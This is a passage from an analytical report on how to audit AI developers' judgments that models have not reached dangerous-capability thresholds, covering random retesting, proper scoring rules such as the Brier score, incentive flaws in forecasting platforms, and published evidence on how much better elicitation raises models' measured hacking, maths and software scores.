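Choosing models at random makes that assumption true by design. Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues (2026), in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, used random sampling to check nurses' heart scans of more than 11,000 Ugandan schoolchildren. They rechecked all 522 children the nurses had flagged for possible rheumatic heart disease, and a random sample of 3,301 the nurses had cleared, drawn separately within age groups. Experts who didn't know the nurses' findings judged the second scans. Among the rechecked children, the nurses had caught 80.3% of cases. The figure fell to 60.0% when the researchers accounted for the cleared children they hadn't rechecked.

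For Heron, the most useful step is to retest a random sample of the 12 remaining models. The table shows how this would narrow the range for its overall miss rate. The lower ends are certain because they count only misses already found. The upper ends are 95% confidence limits, except in the first row, which has no sample, and the last, where the miss rate is known.

| Further models retested at random | No further misses | One further miss |
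|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10–70% | – |
| 4 | 10–35% | 15–50% |
| 6 | 10–25% | 15–35% |
| 8 | 10–20% | 15–30% |
| 12 | 10% | 15% |

If four of the 12 remaining calls were misses, six random retests, as in the row for six models, would avoid all four only about 3% of the time. If the retests find no misses, it is therefore unlikely that more than three of the 12 are misses, or more than five of all 20 (25%). Six retests chosen by Heron would not support that conclusion, because Heron could choose the six models it felt surest about.

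Even at Tarn's minimum of $400,000 each, those six retests would cost $2.4 million. The keeper of a record with many entries could save money by retesting every call that was close to the threshold and a random third of the others. Each miss in that third would count as three in the estimate of total misses. The keeper should draw the sample only after the entries are final, using a public source of random numbers, so that nobody knows in advance which calls will be retested.

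The record should include both the full range and the rate among resolved entries. *Systematic effects of patient factors and scanner/protocol factors*, a study of prostate scans, took a similar precaution. It first counted low-risk patients who had not had a biopsy as free of significant cancer, then repeated the analysis without them to see whether the results changed.

Random sampling doesn't correct for weak retests. The ranges for Heron assume that retesters find the ability whenever the model has it. If they overlook it in one in five of the models that have it, some of the calls that looked correct are also misses, and the true miss rate could be above the upper end of the range.

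## Which scoring rule should be used?

The Brier score is the best single score for a record of determinations, but the record should publish plain counts of calls and misses first. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the later ruling into a number. The rule must be proper, meaning that judges expect their best score when they report what they believe. Several well-known formulas are proper, though some improper ones look fairer.

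### Two proper scores

Let *p* be the probability a judge gives that the model has reached the threshold, and let *y* be 1 if the ruling is "reached" and 0 if it is "not reached". The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the square of the distance between them:

(*p* − *y*)².

The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the judge gave to the answer that proved true:

−ln *p* if *y* = 1, and −ln(1 − *p*) if *y* = 0.

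Both are penalties, so lower is better.

| Stated probability | Brier, if right | Brier, if a miss | Logarithmic, if right | Logarithmic, if a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.163 | 1.90 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.051 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | almost 0 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose a judge believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The expected penalty is

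*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The judge's report has no effect on *q*(1 − *q*), and the other term is smallest when *p* = *q*. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so the minimum is again at *p* = *q*.

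The absolute difference between *p* and *y* is not a proper scoring rule. A judge who believes the probability is 5% would expect a penalty of 0.095 for reporting 5%, but only 0.05 for reporting 0%. Any judge who thought a model was probably below the threshold would minimize their expected penalty by reporting 0%.

Different proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70%, for which one forecaster says 79% and another says 60%. The 79% forecast has the better expected Brier score because it is closer to 70%, but the 60% forecast has the better expected logarithmic score because that score penalises overconfidence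 more heavily.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for extreme forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared solar flare forecasts from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better mean Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its mean logarithmic score was infinite. A single wrong forecast made with complete certainty is enough to make the mean infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic score treats such an error as "an unforgivable sin".

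His objection is weaker for dangerous capabilities, where small probabilities matter. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should apply safeguards at a probability of 1% but not at 0.01%, and the Brier penalties for misses at those two probabilities are nearly the same. But a record of determinations will have few entries, and some rulings will be mistaken. One mistaken "reached" ruling on a 0.01% call would add 9.2 to the total logarithmic penalty, about as much as three misses at 5%. No ruling can add more than 1 to a total Brier penalty, which is the main reason to prefer the Brier score. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, similarly wants scores to depend on many predictions instead of one or two outliers. If the record also includes logarithmic scores, forecasts need a limit like the one in Metaculus' *Scores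 FAQ*, which keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Either score can handle a ruling that is itself a probability. If a panel assigns a probability of 0.6 that a 5% call was a miss, the Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.9025 + 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.5425.

### Splitting a score into its parts

Heron Evaluations, the fictional evaluator that gave each of its 20 calls a 5% chance of being wrong, can now get a full score. Suppose retesters have finished the remaining 12 models and found one more miss, which makes three. Heron's mean Brier score is

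(17 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 20 = 0.1375.

Someone who had said 15% each time would have scored 0.1275, and someone who had said 0% each time would have scored 0.15.

Statisticians split such a score into three parts:

mean Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calculating them requires grouping calls by stated probability. Let *p*ₖ be the probability stated for group *k*, *m*ₖ the share of misses in that group, and *m* the share of misses among all calls.

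- **Calibration error** is the average of (*p*ₖ − *m*ₖ)² over all calls, and measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual miss rates.
- **Discrimination** is the average of (*m*ₖ − *m*)² over all calls, and measures how well the judge separated risky calls from safe ones.
- **Uncertainty** is *m*(1 − *m*), and depends only on how common misses were.

Heron has only one group. Its calibration error is (0.05 − 0.15)² = 0.01, its discrimination is 0 and the uncertainty is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275.

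Heron's discrimination is zero because it gave every model the same probability. Suppose a second fictional evaluator, Curlew, judged the same models but gave 5% to ten of them and 30% to the other ten, and all three misses were in the 30% group. Curlew's calibration error is about 0.001 and its discrimination is 0.0225, for a mean score of 0.106. Most of its advantage over Heron comes from its higher discrimination.

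The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare evaluators who judged different models. An evaluator who put the chance of a miss at 5% every time, and had misses in exactly 5% of their calls, would score 0.0475. One who said 15% and was right about that rate would score 0.1275, which is far worse, even though both were perfectly calibrated and neither could tell one model from another.

The gap of 0.01 between Heron and the person who said 15% is too small to prove much. With one fewer miss, the two would have tied. Even if the true miss rate were 15%, someone who said 5% would get the better score in about 18% of 20-call records and tie in another 23%. A gap of 0.01 would need about 200 independent calls to be twice its standard error.

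Real forecasters are also hard to rank. Witkowski and colleagues studied 210 pairs of people who had answered at least 60 of the same geopolitical questions. For each pair, they drew two separate sets of 30 questions and compared the Brier scores on each. The same person scored better on both sets only 71% of the time. If the better forecaster wins on each set with probability *c*, the same person wins on both with probability *c*² + (1 − *c*)², so *c* was about 82%, and ranking a pair on 30 resolved questions gave the wrong order nearly one time in five.

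### Why a bigger penalty for misses backfires

Since a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, it is tempting to multiply the penalty for a miss, say by five. But this makes the Brier score improper. A judge who believes *q* and reports *p* would expect a penalty of

5*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

This is smallest where its slope, −10*q*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *q*)*p*, is zero, which gives

*p* = 5*q* / (1 + 4*q*).

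For *q* = 5%, the best report is 0.25/1.2, or about 21%, which lowers the expected penalty from 0.228 to 0.198. Chan expected this kind of overestimation if regulators penalised underestimates more than overestimates. Readers who saw 21% could not tell whether the judge believed 21% or 5%.

The distortion follows a known formula, so the record keeper can undo it. The judge reports *p*, and the keeper converts it to 5*p*/(1 + 4*p*) before applying the five-times penalty. The judge has no reason to exaggerate because the keeper has already made the adjustment that minimises the judge's expected penalty. A 5% call then receives a penalty of 0.043 if it is right and 3.13 if it is a miss. Brehmer (2018), in *Properization*, shows that this kind of conversion can make any scoring rule proper under standard technical conditions.

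The repaired rule gives more weight to the low probabilities at which a cautious developer's decisions change. Suppose a developer considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. By the formula for precautionary calls, it should apply safeguards whenever the probability is above 10%. If it had relied on Heron's forecasts of 5%, it would have left all 20 models unprotected, and the three misses would have been as bad as 27 false alarms. If it had relied on the forecasts of 15%, it would have protected all 20, and 17 of those would have been false alarms. A developer that acts at 3% or at 20% would have made the same decisions with either set of forecasts.

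Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that every proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum of such costs over all decision thresholds. A threshold θ is the probability above which someone would act. The Brier score gives every θ the same weight. The logarithmic score has weights proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grow without limit near 0 and 1. The repaired rule has weights proportional to 1/(1 + 4θ)³, so thresholds near 0 count about 125 times as much as those near 1.

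The keeper can also choose the weights directly, for example by using the Beta family of rules, in which two numbers set where the weight is concentrated. Beta(2,8) peaks at 12.5%, while Beta(2,20) peaks at 5% and would suit a developer that acts at that probability.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) found in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* that a scoring rule's weights can affect what a forecaster learns. They trained copies of one AI model to forecast news events, each with a different proper scoring rule. On test questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes", the average calibration gap was 4.5 percentage points for the copy trained with Beta(2,8), 5.7 for the copy trained with Brier, and 9.5 for the copy trained with Beta(8,8), which concentrates its weight near 50%. The main comparison had only one training run per rule, and human judges may not learn the same way.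 But the results suggest that the weight should be concentrated in the range where judges will make most of their forecasts.

The scoring rule should give some weight to every range of probability thresholds. In a simulation in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), neither an ideal forecaster nor one that distorted the same information ever gave a probability above 50%. A rule that ignored all thresholds up to 50% would therefore have ranked them equally.

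The keeper must also fix the weights before any results arrive, because changing them can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes two invented forecasters who predict how long an event will take. One does better for users whose decisions depend on the next six months, and the other when the range extends to 12 months.

Developers and the public may disagree about how bad a miss is, so a weighted score should only supplement the Brier score. Weighting also doesn't add much evidence. Under the repaired five-times rule, Heron scores 0.507 and the person who said 15% scores 0.398. This gap looks much more impressive than the Brier gap of 0.01, but it comes from the same three misses.

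### Giving no credit for easy calls

An evaluator can also lower its mean Brier score by judging models that are obviously weak. If Heron added 80 correct calls on small, old models, giving each a 0.1% chance of having reached the threshold, its mean score would fall from 0.1375 to 0.0275, even though it had become no better at judging the difficult models.

Judges also have a reason to avoid hard questions. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that a forecaster with a mean Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is below one half, scores better on average by skipping every question whose true probability is between *a* and 1 − *a*, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. A judge with a mean score of 0.1275 therefore has an incentive to skip any model with a 15–85% chance of having reached the threshold, although those are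 the models for which a good judgment would be most useful.

The remedy is to compare each call with a reference forecast *r* for the same model:

(*p* − *y*)² − (*r* − *y*)².

A negative result means the judge did better than the reference. The rule remains proper because the judge cannot affect the subtracted score. If the reference forecaster also gives the weak models 0.1%, Heron gets no credit for those 80 calls.

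This works only with a suitable reference. Metaculus' Baseline score, which is based on the logarithmic score, compares each yes-or-no forecast with 50%. Perfect foresight would score +100, and always saying 50% would score 0. On that scale, Heron would average about +29 despite missing three times as often as it expected, because 50% is a very poor forecast for models that are mostly below the threshold. A reference of 15% for every model would be better, but Heron would still gain about 0.0225 from each trivial call.

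The reference should therefore vary with the model. Before seeing the developer's probability, a few independent forecasters could use public facts, such as the model's size and test scores, to estimate for the keeper the chance that it has reached the threshold. This resembles the control group that Chan suggested. The judges should not supply the reference. Sempere and Lawsen describe how people on a forecasting platform could improve their relative scores by making bad forecasts from fake accounts.

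If several people supply the reference, the keeper should average their forecasts and score that average, rather than average their scores. Otherwise, someone could beat the reference without knowing anything about the model. For example, if one person says 5% and another says 25%, someone who copied their average forecast, 15%, would beat the average of their scores by 0.01 whatever the ruling.

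The record should include both the total and the mean of these differences. If it included only the mean, a judge who usually beats the reference by a lot would have a reason to skip models on which the reference is already nearly right.

### How some platforms made a proper score improper

Sempere and Lawsen prove that Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other platforms run by Cultivate Labs used an improper scoring rule, although each daily forecast got an ordinary Brier score. Forecasters could revise their probabilities, and the platform averaged their daily scores up to the day the question resolved. The first few days made up the whole average if the event happened early, but only a small part of it if the event never happened. A forecaster could therefore gain by overstating the probability at the start.

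Their example is an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. Otherwise, the question resolves "no" after 52 weeks. A forecaster reports *p* for the first two weeks and then 0%, so the expected penalty is

0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*p*².

The best report is about 74%, more than seven times the true probability.

Sempere and Lawsen cite a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which early forecasts were too high in roughly the way the rule rewarded. They don't think forecasters did this consciously, and one question can't show that the rule was the cause. Good Judgment, which runs Good Judgment Open, told them it already knew about the problem. It had raised the flaw during a US intelligence research programme, but other participants voted against correcting it. The company said its in-house platform for superforecasters has a proper rule.

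A record of determinations could easily have the same flaw, because testers may prove a miss at any time but an entry can't resolve as "not reached" until the deadline. Suppose Tarn Labs believed there was a 5% chance that outsiders would show within a month that Larch 2 had reached the threshold, and no chance after that. If the record averaged Tarn's daily penalties until a 12-month entry resolved, Tarn would minimize its expected penalty by reporting 39% for the first month.

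Metaculus avoids this by fixing the weight of each day in advance and scoring the days after an early resolution as zero. This keeps the scoring rule proper, but on a one-year forecast, a miss discovered after one month would receive only a twelfth of the normal penalty. A record of determinations should score the probability in the original entry once, at full weight, and treat any revision as a new entry.

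Prizes can also reward dishonest forecasts, even under a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five questions in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed with 30 others. Honest forecasts put this forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of them raised that to 17.3%. Surprising forecasts help in a short contest because one that happens to be right beats everyone who gave the sensible answer. The record should therefore not name a best evaluator of the year, particularly while each evaluator has only a few resolved calls.

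### Provisional scores for unresolved entries

Some entries will not be retested for a long time. Until then, the keeper can score a forecast against other people's estimates. Witkowski and colleagues call such an estimate a proxy and use the penalty (*p* − proxy)². This rule is proper if the proxy is correct on average, even if it is wrong in individual cases.

Proxy scoring was tested on 98 geopolitical questions with 426 forecasters. The proxy for each outcome was the average forecast *m*, pushed towards 0 or 1 by the formula *m*²/(*m*² + (1 − *m*)²). With 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better of two forecasters about 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome-based scores, probably because scores based on so few yes-or-no results depend heavily on luck.

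Other experiments also had encouraging results:

- An early version of *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) describes a test on more than 1,000 people who forecast over 100 geopolitical events. Scores calculated without the outcomes closely matched the true Brier scores.
- Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tried five ways of scoring people against their peers on 14 sets of forecasts. Averaging only the forecasts of the top scorers gave more accurate results than several standard ways of combining everyone's, whichever of the five methods they used.
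- Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, asked people to predict other forecasters' answers. Those people were as accurate as a group scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend this last method for long-range questions that are difficult to score objectively.

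These methods are less reliable for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators may all make the same mistake. The method in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu et al., 2023) requires at least three judges per question, many similar questions, and errors that are independent once the true answer is taken into account. It estimates how often the judges are wrong from how often pairs and groups of three agree. If all the judges used the same weak elicitation and so missed the same capability, the method would treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

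Suppose three evaluators give a model a 5% chance of having reached the threshold and a fourth, who found a better scaffold, gives it 40%. If the proxy is 5%, the fourth evaluator gets a penalty of 0.1225 and the others get none. If a retest later shows that the model had reached the threshold, the fourth evaluator's Brier penalty is 0.36 and the others' is 0.9025. The formula that Witkowski and colleagues used would increase the fourth evaluator's penalty against the proxy, because it turns an average of 5% into a proxy of 0.3%.

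The record should label proxy scores as provisional, exclude them from any average based on rulings, and replace them when a ruling arrives. A large disagreement between evaluators is more useful as a reason to retest the model soon.

### What to publish

The record should start with the number of calls each evaluator has made, how many are resolved, unresolved or void, and how many were misses. A calibration table should follow. For Heron and Curlew it would look like this:

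| Evaluator | Stated probability | Resolved calls | Misses expected | Actual misses | 95% range for the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 5% | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3–38% |
| Curlew | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0–31% |
| Curlew | 30% | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7–65% |

The table shows that Heron had more misses than it expected, but that 5% is still within the range. If its 5% were right, it would have three or more misses about 8% of the time. Readers couldn't learn either fact from a mean Brier score of 0.1375. They can also use the counts and probabilities to calculate any score they like, but they can't work back from a score to the counts. The table is still correct if the keeper later chooses a poor reference or poor weights.

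Each stated probability should have its own row while there are few calls. If the keeper combined all of Curlew's calls into one row, the table would show an average forecast of 17.5% and a miss rate of 15%, and readers could not see that Curlew had separated the risky models from the safe ones.

After the table, the record can show the mean Brier score and its three parts, then the comparison with the reference forecast, and finally a weighted score and its weights.

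People who find Brier scores hard to read may prefer the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines it as one minus the square root of the mean Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. Heron's index is 62.9%, and the person who said 15% has an index of 64.3%. Kučinskas and colleagues describe the index as strictly proper, but a reader correctly questions this in a comment on their post. For a single call, the index depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome, so a judge who believes the probability is 5% gets the best expected index by claiming 0%. The record can display the index, but any reward or penalty for evaluators should depend on the Brier score.

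## How often do capability tests read too low?

Nobody knows how often a developer judges a model to be below a threshold it has reached. Researchers have instead measured the elicitation gap, which is how much a model's score rises when they test it again with a better scaffold, more computing power or more attempts. The gaps they report range from zero to 95 percentage points, and the largest are in hacking.

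### The measured gaps

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes the most dramatic cases, which date from 2024. In a project called Naptime, Google's security team Project Zero reran two of Meta's hacking tests with an improved agent. Petrov and Volkov's colleagues at Palisade Research spent five weeks working on an agent for capture-the-flag exercises.

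Later studies mostly changed the computing budget. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each task, which keeps costs down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the cap on hacking tasks in *More compute, more capability*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised it for three Claude and three GPT models on tests of mathematics, expert knowledge, software engineering and medicine. METR (2026) instead replaced its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models.

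| Test | Model | What the retesters changed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: buffer overflows | Not named | Naptime agent | 5% → 100% | Petrov and Volkov |
| Hacking: advanced memory corruption | Not named | Naptime agent | 24% → 76% | Petrov and Volkov |
| Hacking: capture the flag | GPT-4o | Five weeks of work on the agent | 40% → 92% | Petrov and Volkov |
| Hacking: AISI's short tasks | A recent frontier model | 2.5 million → 50 million tokens | Time horizon of about 40 minutes → 4 hours | AISI |
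| Mathematics: FrontierMath | Average of six | 1 million → 10 million tokens | +11.7 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Expert knowledge: Humanity's Last Exam | Average of six | 64,000 → 5 million tokens | +11.9 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Software: TerminalBench | Average of six | 7.3 million → 10 million tokens | +1.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Software: SWE-Bench Pro | Average of six | 16 million → 30 million tokens | +0.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
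| Medicine: HealthBench | Average of six | 16,000 → 10 million tokens | +0.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Software: METR's tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code instead of METR's scaffold | No significant change | METR |
| Software: METR's tasks | GPT-5 | Codex instead of METR's scaffold | No significant change | METR |

The first three rows need some caution. Petrov and Volkov don't name the model behind the Naptime results. They list GPT-4o for the capture-the-flag exercises, but they take the 40% score from a 2023 paper, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. The 40% score may therefore belong to an older model, in which case some of the 52-point gain came from a better model rather than better elicitation.

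AISI's result is more relevant to current models. Its time horizon is the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, whereas METR's main measure uses 50%. Twenty times as many tokens made AISI's horizon about six times as long. Across the best recent models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

An attacker could easily afford attempts at the 50-million-token cap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers joint work with the testing company Irregular, reports that these attempts cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even the higher cap was too low to show the models' full ability, because all ten models that AISI tested on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached it, according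 to McFadyen and colleagues.

Token caps matter because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. One of its practice networks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. A low cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so a capped test is least reliable on the tasks that are usually most like the harm a threshold describes.

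### Gaps by field

Larger token budgets added about 12 points on average in mathematics and expert knowledge, although the gain varied widely between models and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. They added almost nothing in software and medicine, but these small gains depend on the starting budget. Software tests already allow large budgets, so McFadyen and colleagues were adding tokens to runs that had mostly finished. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million on the same two software tests, performance rose by about 25%.

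Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer and counted the best, scores rose by 6 points in mathematics, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and the medical test, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Even in medicine, where a bigger token budget did not help, a test that accepted only the first answer would have understated what the model could produce.

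An attacker could benefit from those extra answers only if they could recognise the right one. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker gets such feedback from the attack itself, which either works or doesn't. A novice trying to make a pathogen can't easily tell which of five answers is right, so counting the best of the five would overstate how much the model helps. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests.

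None of the retests in the table concerns biological or chemical weapons, and only the software tests bear on AI research. Anyone estimating the gap for those thresholds has to use a figure from another field. The hacking figures are probably too high for biology, because the gains in hacking came from trying things and checking the result. The medical figure of 0.3 points is probably too low, because it doesn't include the benefit of repeated attempts.

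### More testers

A developer's own staff can also overlook abilities that outsiders would find. Petrov and Volkov tested this in March 2025 by inviting outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking contests against human players. For the first contest, they chose 20 challenges and expected one of their own agents to solve about half. That agent solved 14, while four of the seven agents in the contest each solved 19. The organisers spent $7,500 on prizes.

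Development time had little connection to results. One team spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another spent 17, and both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. So did Claude Code with some extra instructions. The challenges may have been too easy to separate these agents, since each could have solved only one more.

The second contest was harder. The best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, and the adapted Claude Code solved only five. Palisade had not set it up to interact with other machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. Testers who had run only that agent could easily have blamed its low score on a lack of ability rather than on the missing connection. The contests show that a few outside teams can expose a weak setup cheaply, but they don't give a clean measure of the elicitation gap, because different teams could use different models.

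### Retests that changed little

METR compared scaffolds and found no such improvement. Claude Code beat METR's own scaffold in 50.7% of resampled results for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

One explanation is that companies designed these tools for working with a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although no user was present. METR thought better instructions could still bring moderate gains, but its earlier trials of these tools with a few other models had also found no major improvement. The results suggest that a competent scaffold now achieves most of the performance of a specialised one on software tasks, whereas the 2024 gains came from replacing poor scaffolds.

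METR's revisions of its own estimates are mostly not evidence of larger gaps between measured and actual capability, because METR attributes most of the movement to changes in its tasks and to chance. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, an increase of 55%. The estimates for OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose 29% and 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell 35% and 57%. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. When it ran five models on the old tasks with new testing software, two estimates rose and three fell.

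These estimates are uncertain enough to hide a real gap between a model's measured and actual capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and reports that METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in March 2026. The top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom, so a retest could double the estimate and still fall well inside the interval.

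### Outdated models in academic papers

Academic papers can make AI look weaker than it is by testing old models, even when their elicitation is sound. *Frontier Lag*, an audit from September 2026, identified 18,574 papers published between 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of them, it used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

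The median paper was 10.45 index points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and this median gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The true figure may be smaller, because most papers don't give a test date and the audit had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may also reflect more careful work in general, so neither figure is clearly the better estimate for the whole literature.

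The articles often omitted settings as well. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. The audit includes a hypothetical example of how small losses could compound. If each of nine choices, such as tools or prompts, preserved 95% of a model's ability, and their effects were independent, the model would show only 63% of that ability (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). In practice the choices interact, and a good one can make up for a bad one.

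*Frontier Lag* did not rerun any of the tests, so it can't show how many of the papers' conclusions would change. The gap it measures is also between different models, while an elicitation gap concerns a single model. The paper matters for determinations mainly because an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. An expert who forms an opinion of current models from such papers will tend to initially underestimate the probability that a new model has reached a threshold.

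### Tests that read too high

Other evidence suggests that capability tests can read too high. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain open-source software to review 296 code changes written by AI models. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a test that marks a solution as correct if it passes automated checks. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. They also rejected 32% of a sample of human changes that the projects had accepted. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the models' scores from the maintainers were still about 24 points lower than the automated scores.

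This doesn't clearly show a lack of ability, because the models had one attempt and no comments from a reviewer, while human programmers usually revise their work. METR thinks better elicitation could fix many of the problems. The study's test therefore overstates how useful a model is today and may understate what it could do with help.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, and a hacker doesn't need well-written code to break into a network. Code quality matters more for a threshold on automating AI research, because researchers have to build on one another's work.

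Poor judgment may be a more serious barrier to reaching that threshold. Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks to METR's tests in their November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer that tested only coding would have missed these weaknesses and might have raised a false alarm.

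Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the overstatement is enormous. He takes estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time and compares them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. But they are extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured directly by METR, and the companies' tasks are different from METR's. The comparison is a good reason to distrust such extrapolations, but it doesn't measure how far any actual test overstated a model's ability.

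Automated grading can also make scores too low. OpenAI warns that the checks in coding tests may reject working solutions, because programmers wrote them for one particular change. In METR's study, this affected one problem in the small sample of 27 that the maintainers examined.

### Why there is no base rate of misses

A gap produces a miss only if it carries the model over the threshold. Let *b* be the best score the original testers got, *g* the elicitation gap and *T* the score that counts as reaching the threshold. A below-threshold call is a miss when

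*b* < *T* ≤ *b* + *g*.

The miss rate therefore depends on both the size of the gap and how close the models were to the threshold. Suppose *T* is 60% and better elicitation would add 12 points to every model's score, about the average gain in mathematics. If the models judged below the threshold had scores spread evenly between 0% and 60%, one call in five would be a miss. The miss rate would be zero if they all scored below 40%, and 100% if they all scored between 50% and 60%.

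The first of these is no better supported than the other two, because nobody has collected the scores of models that developers judged to be below their thresholds. An average gap also hides the cases that matter. If nine models in ten gain nothing and the tenth gains 60 points, the average gain is only 6 points, but the tenth model may cross the threshold even if it started with a very low score.

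The published gaps are also not a fair sample. Researchers have more reason to write up a jump from 5% to 100% than a retest that found nothing, and people are more likely to retest a model that has raised suspicion. METR's scaffold comparison is an exception. AISI and McFadyen and colleagues reduced this problem by running the same procedure on several models and reporting small gains as well as large ones, but they still chose which tests to use.

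To calculate the base rate, someone would need two numbers:

- **The numerator** is the number of below-threshold calls on models that had in fact reached the threshold. None of the retests in the table checked a developer's call against the threshold in its own framework.
- **The denominator** is the number of below-threshold calls that developers have made. It should include the implied ones, such as OpenAI's that GPT-6.2 had not reached Critical in biology, and the calls on models that companies never released.

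The denominator would be easier to get. Developers could publish it now by counting their own rulings, though outsiders can't make that count. METR's public results are no substitute, because METR skips some models and tells readers not to treat its list as "a complete record of the most capable models". The mid-2026 version, for example, had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Counting the tests that read too low requires retesting the models, and outsiders can no longer retest some of them. When METR updated its time horizons, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others from public use.

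A few cases come close to being misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking abilities in some models than developers had measured before release. That is the right comparison, but the greater abilities may still fall below the threshold. METR's November review of Anthropic does concern a threshold, which METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed by July. But the dispute is over how to measure the speed of research, and nobody claims that better elicitation revealed a hidden ability.

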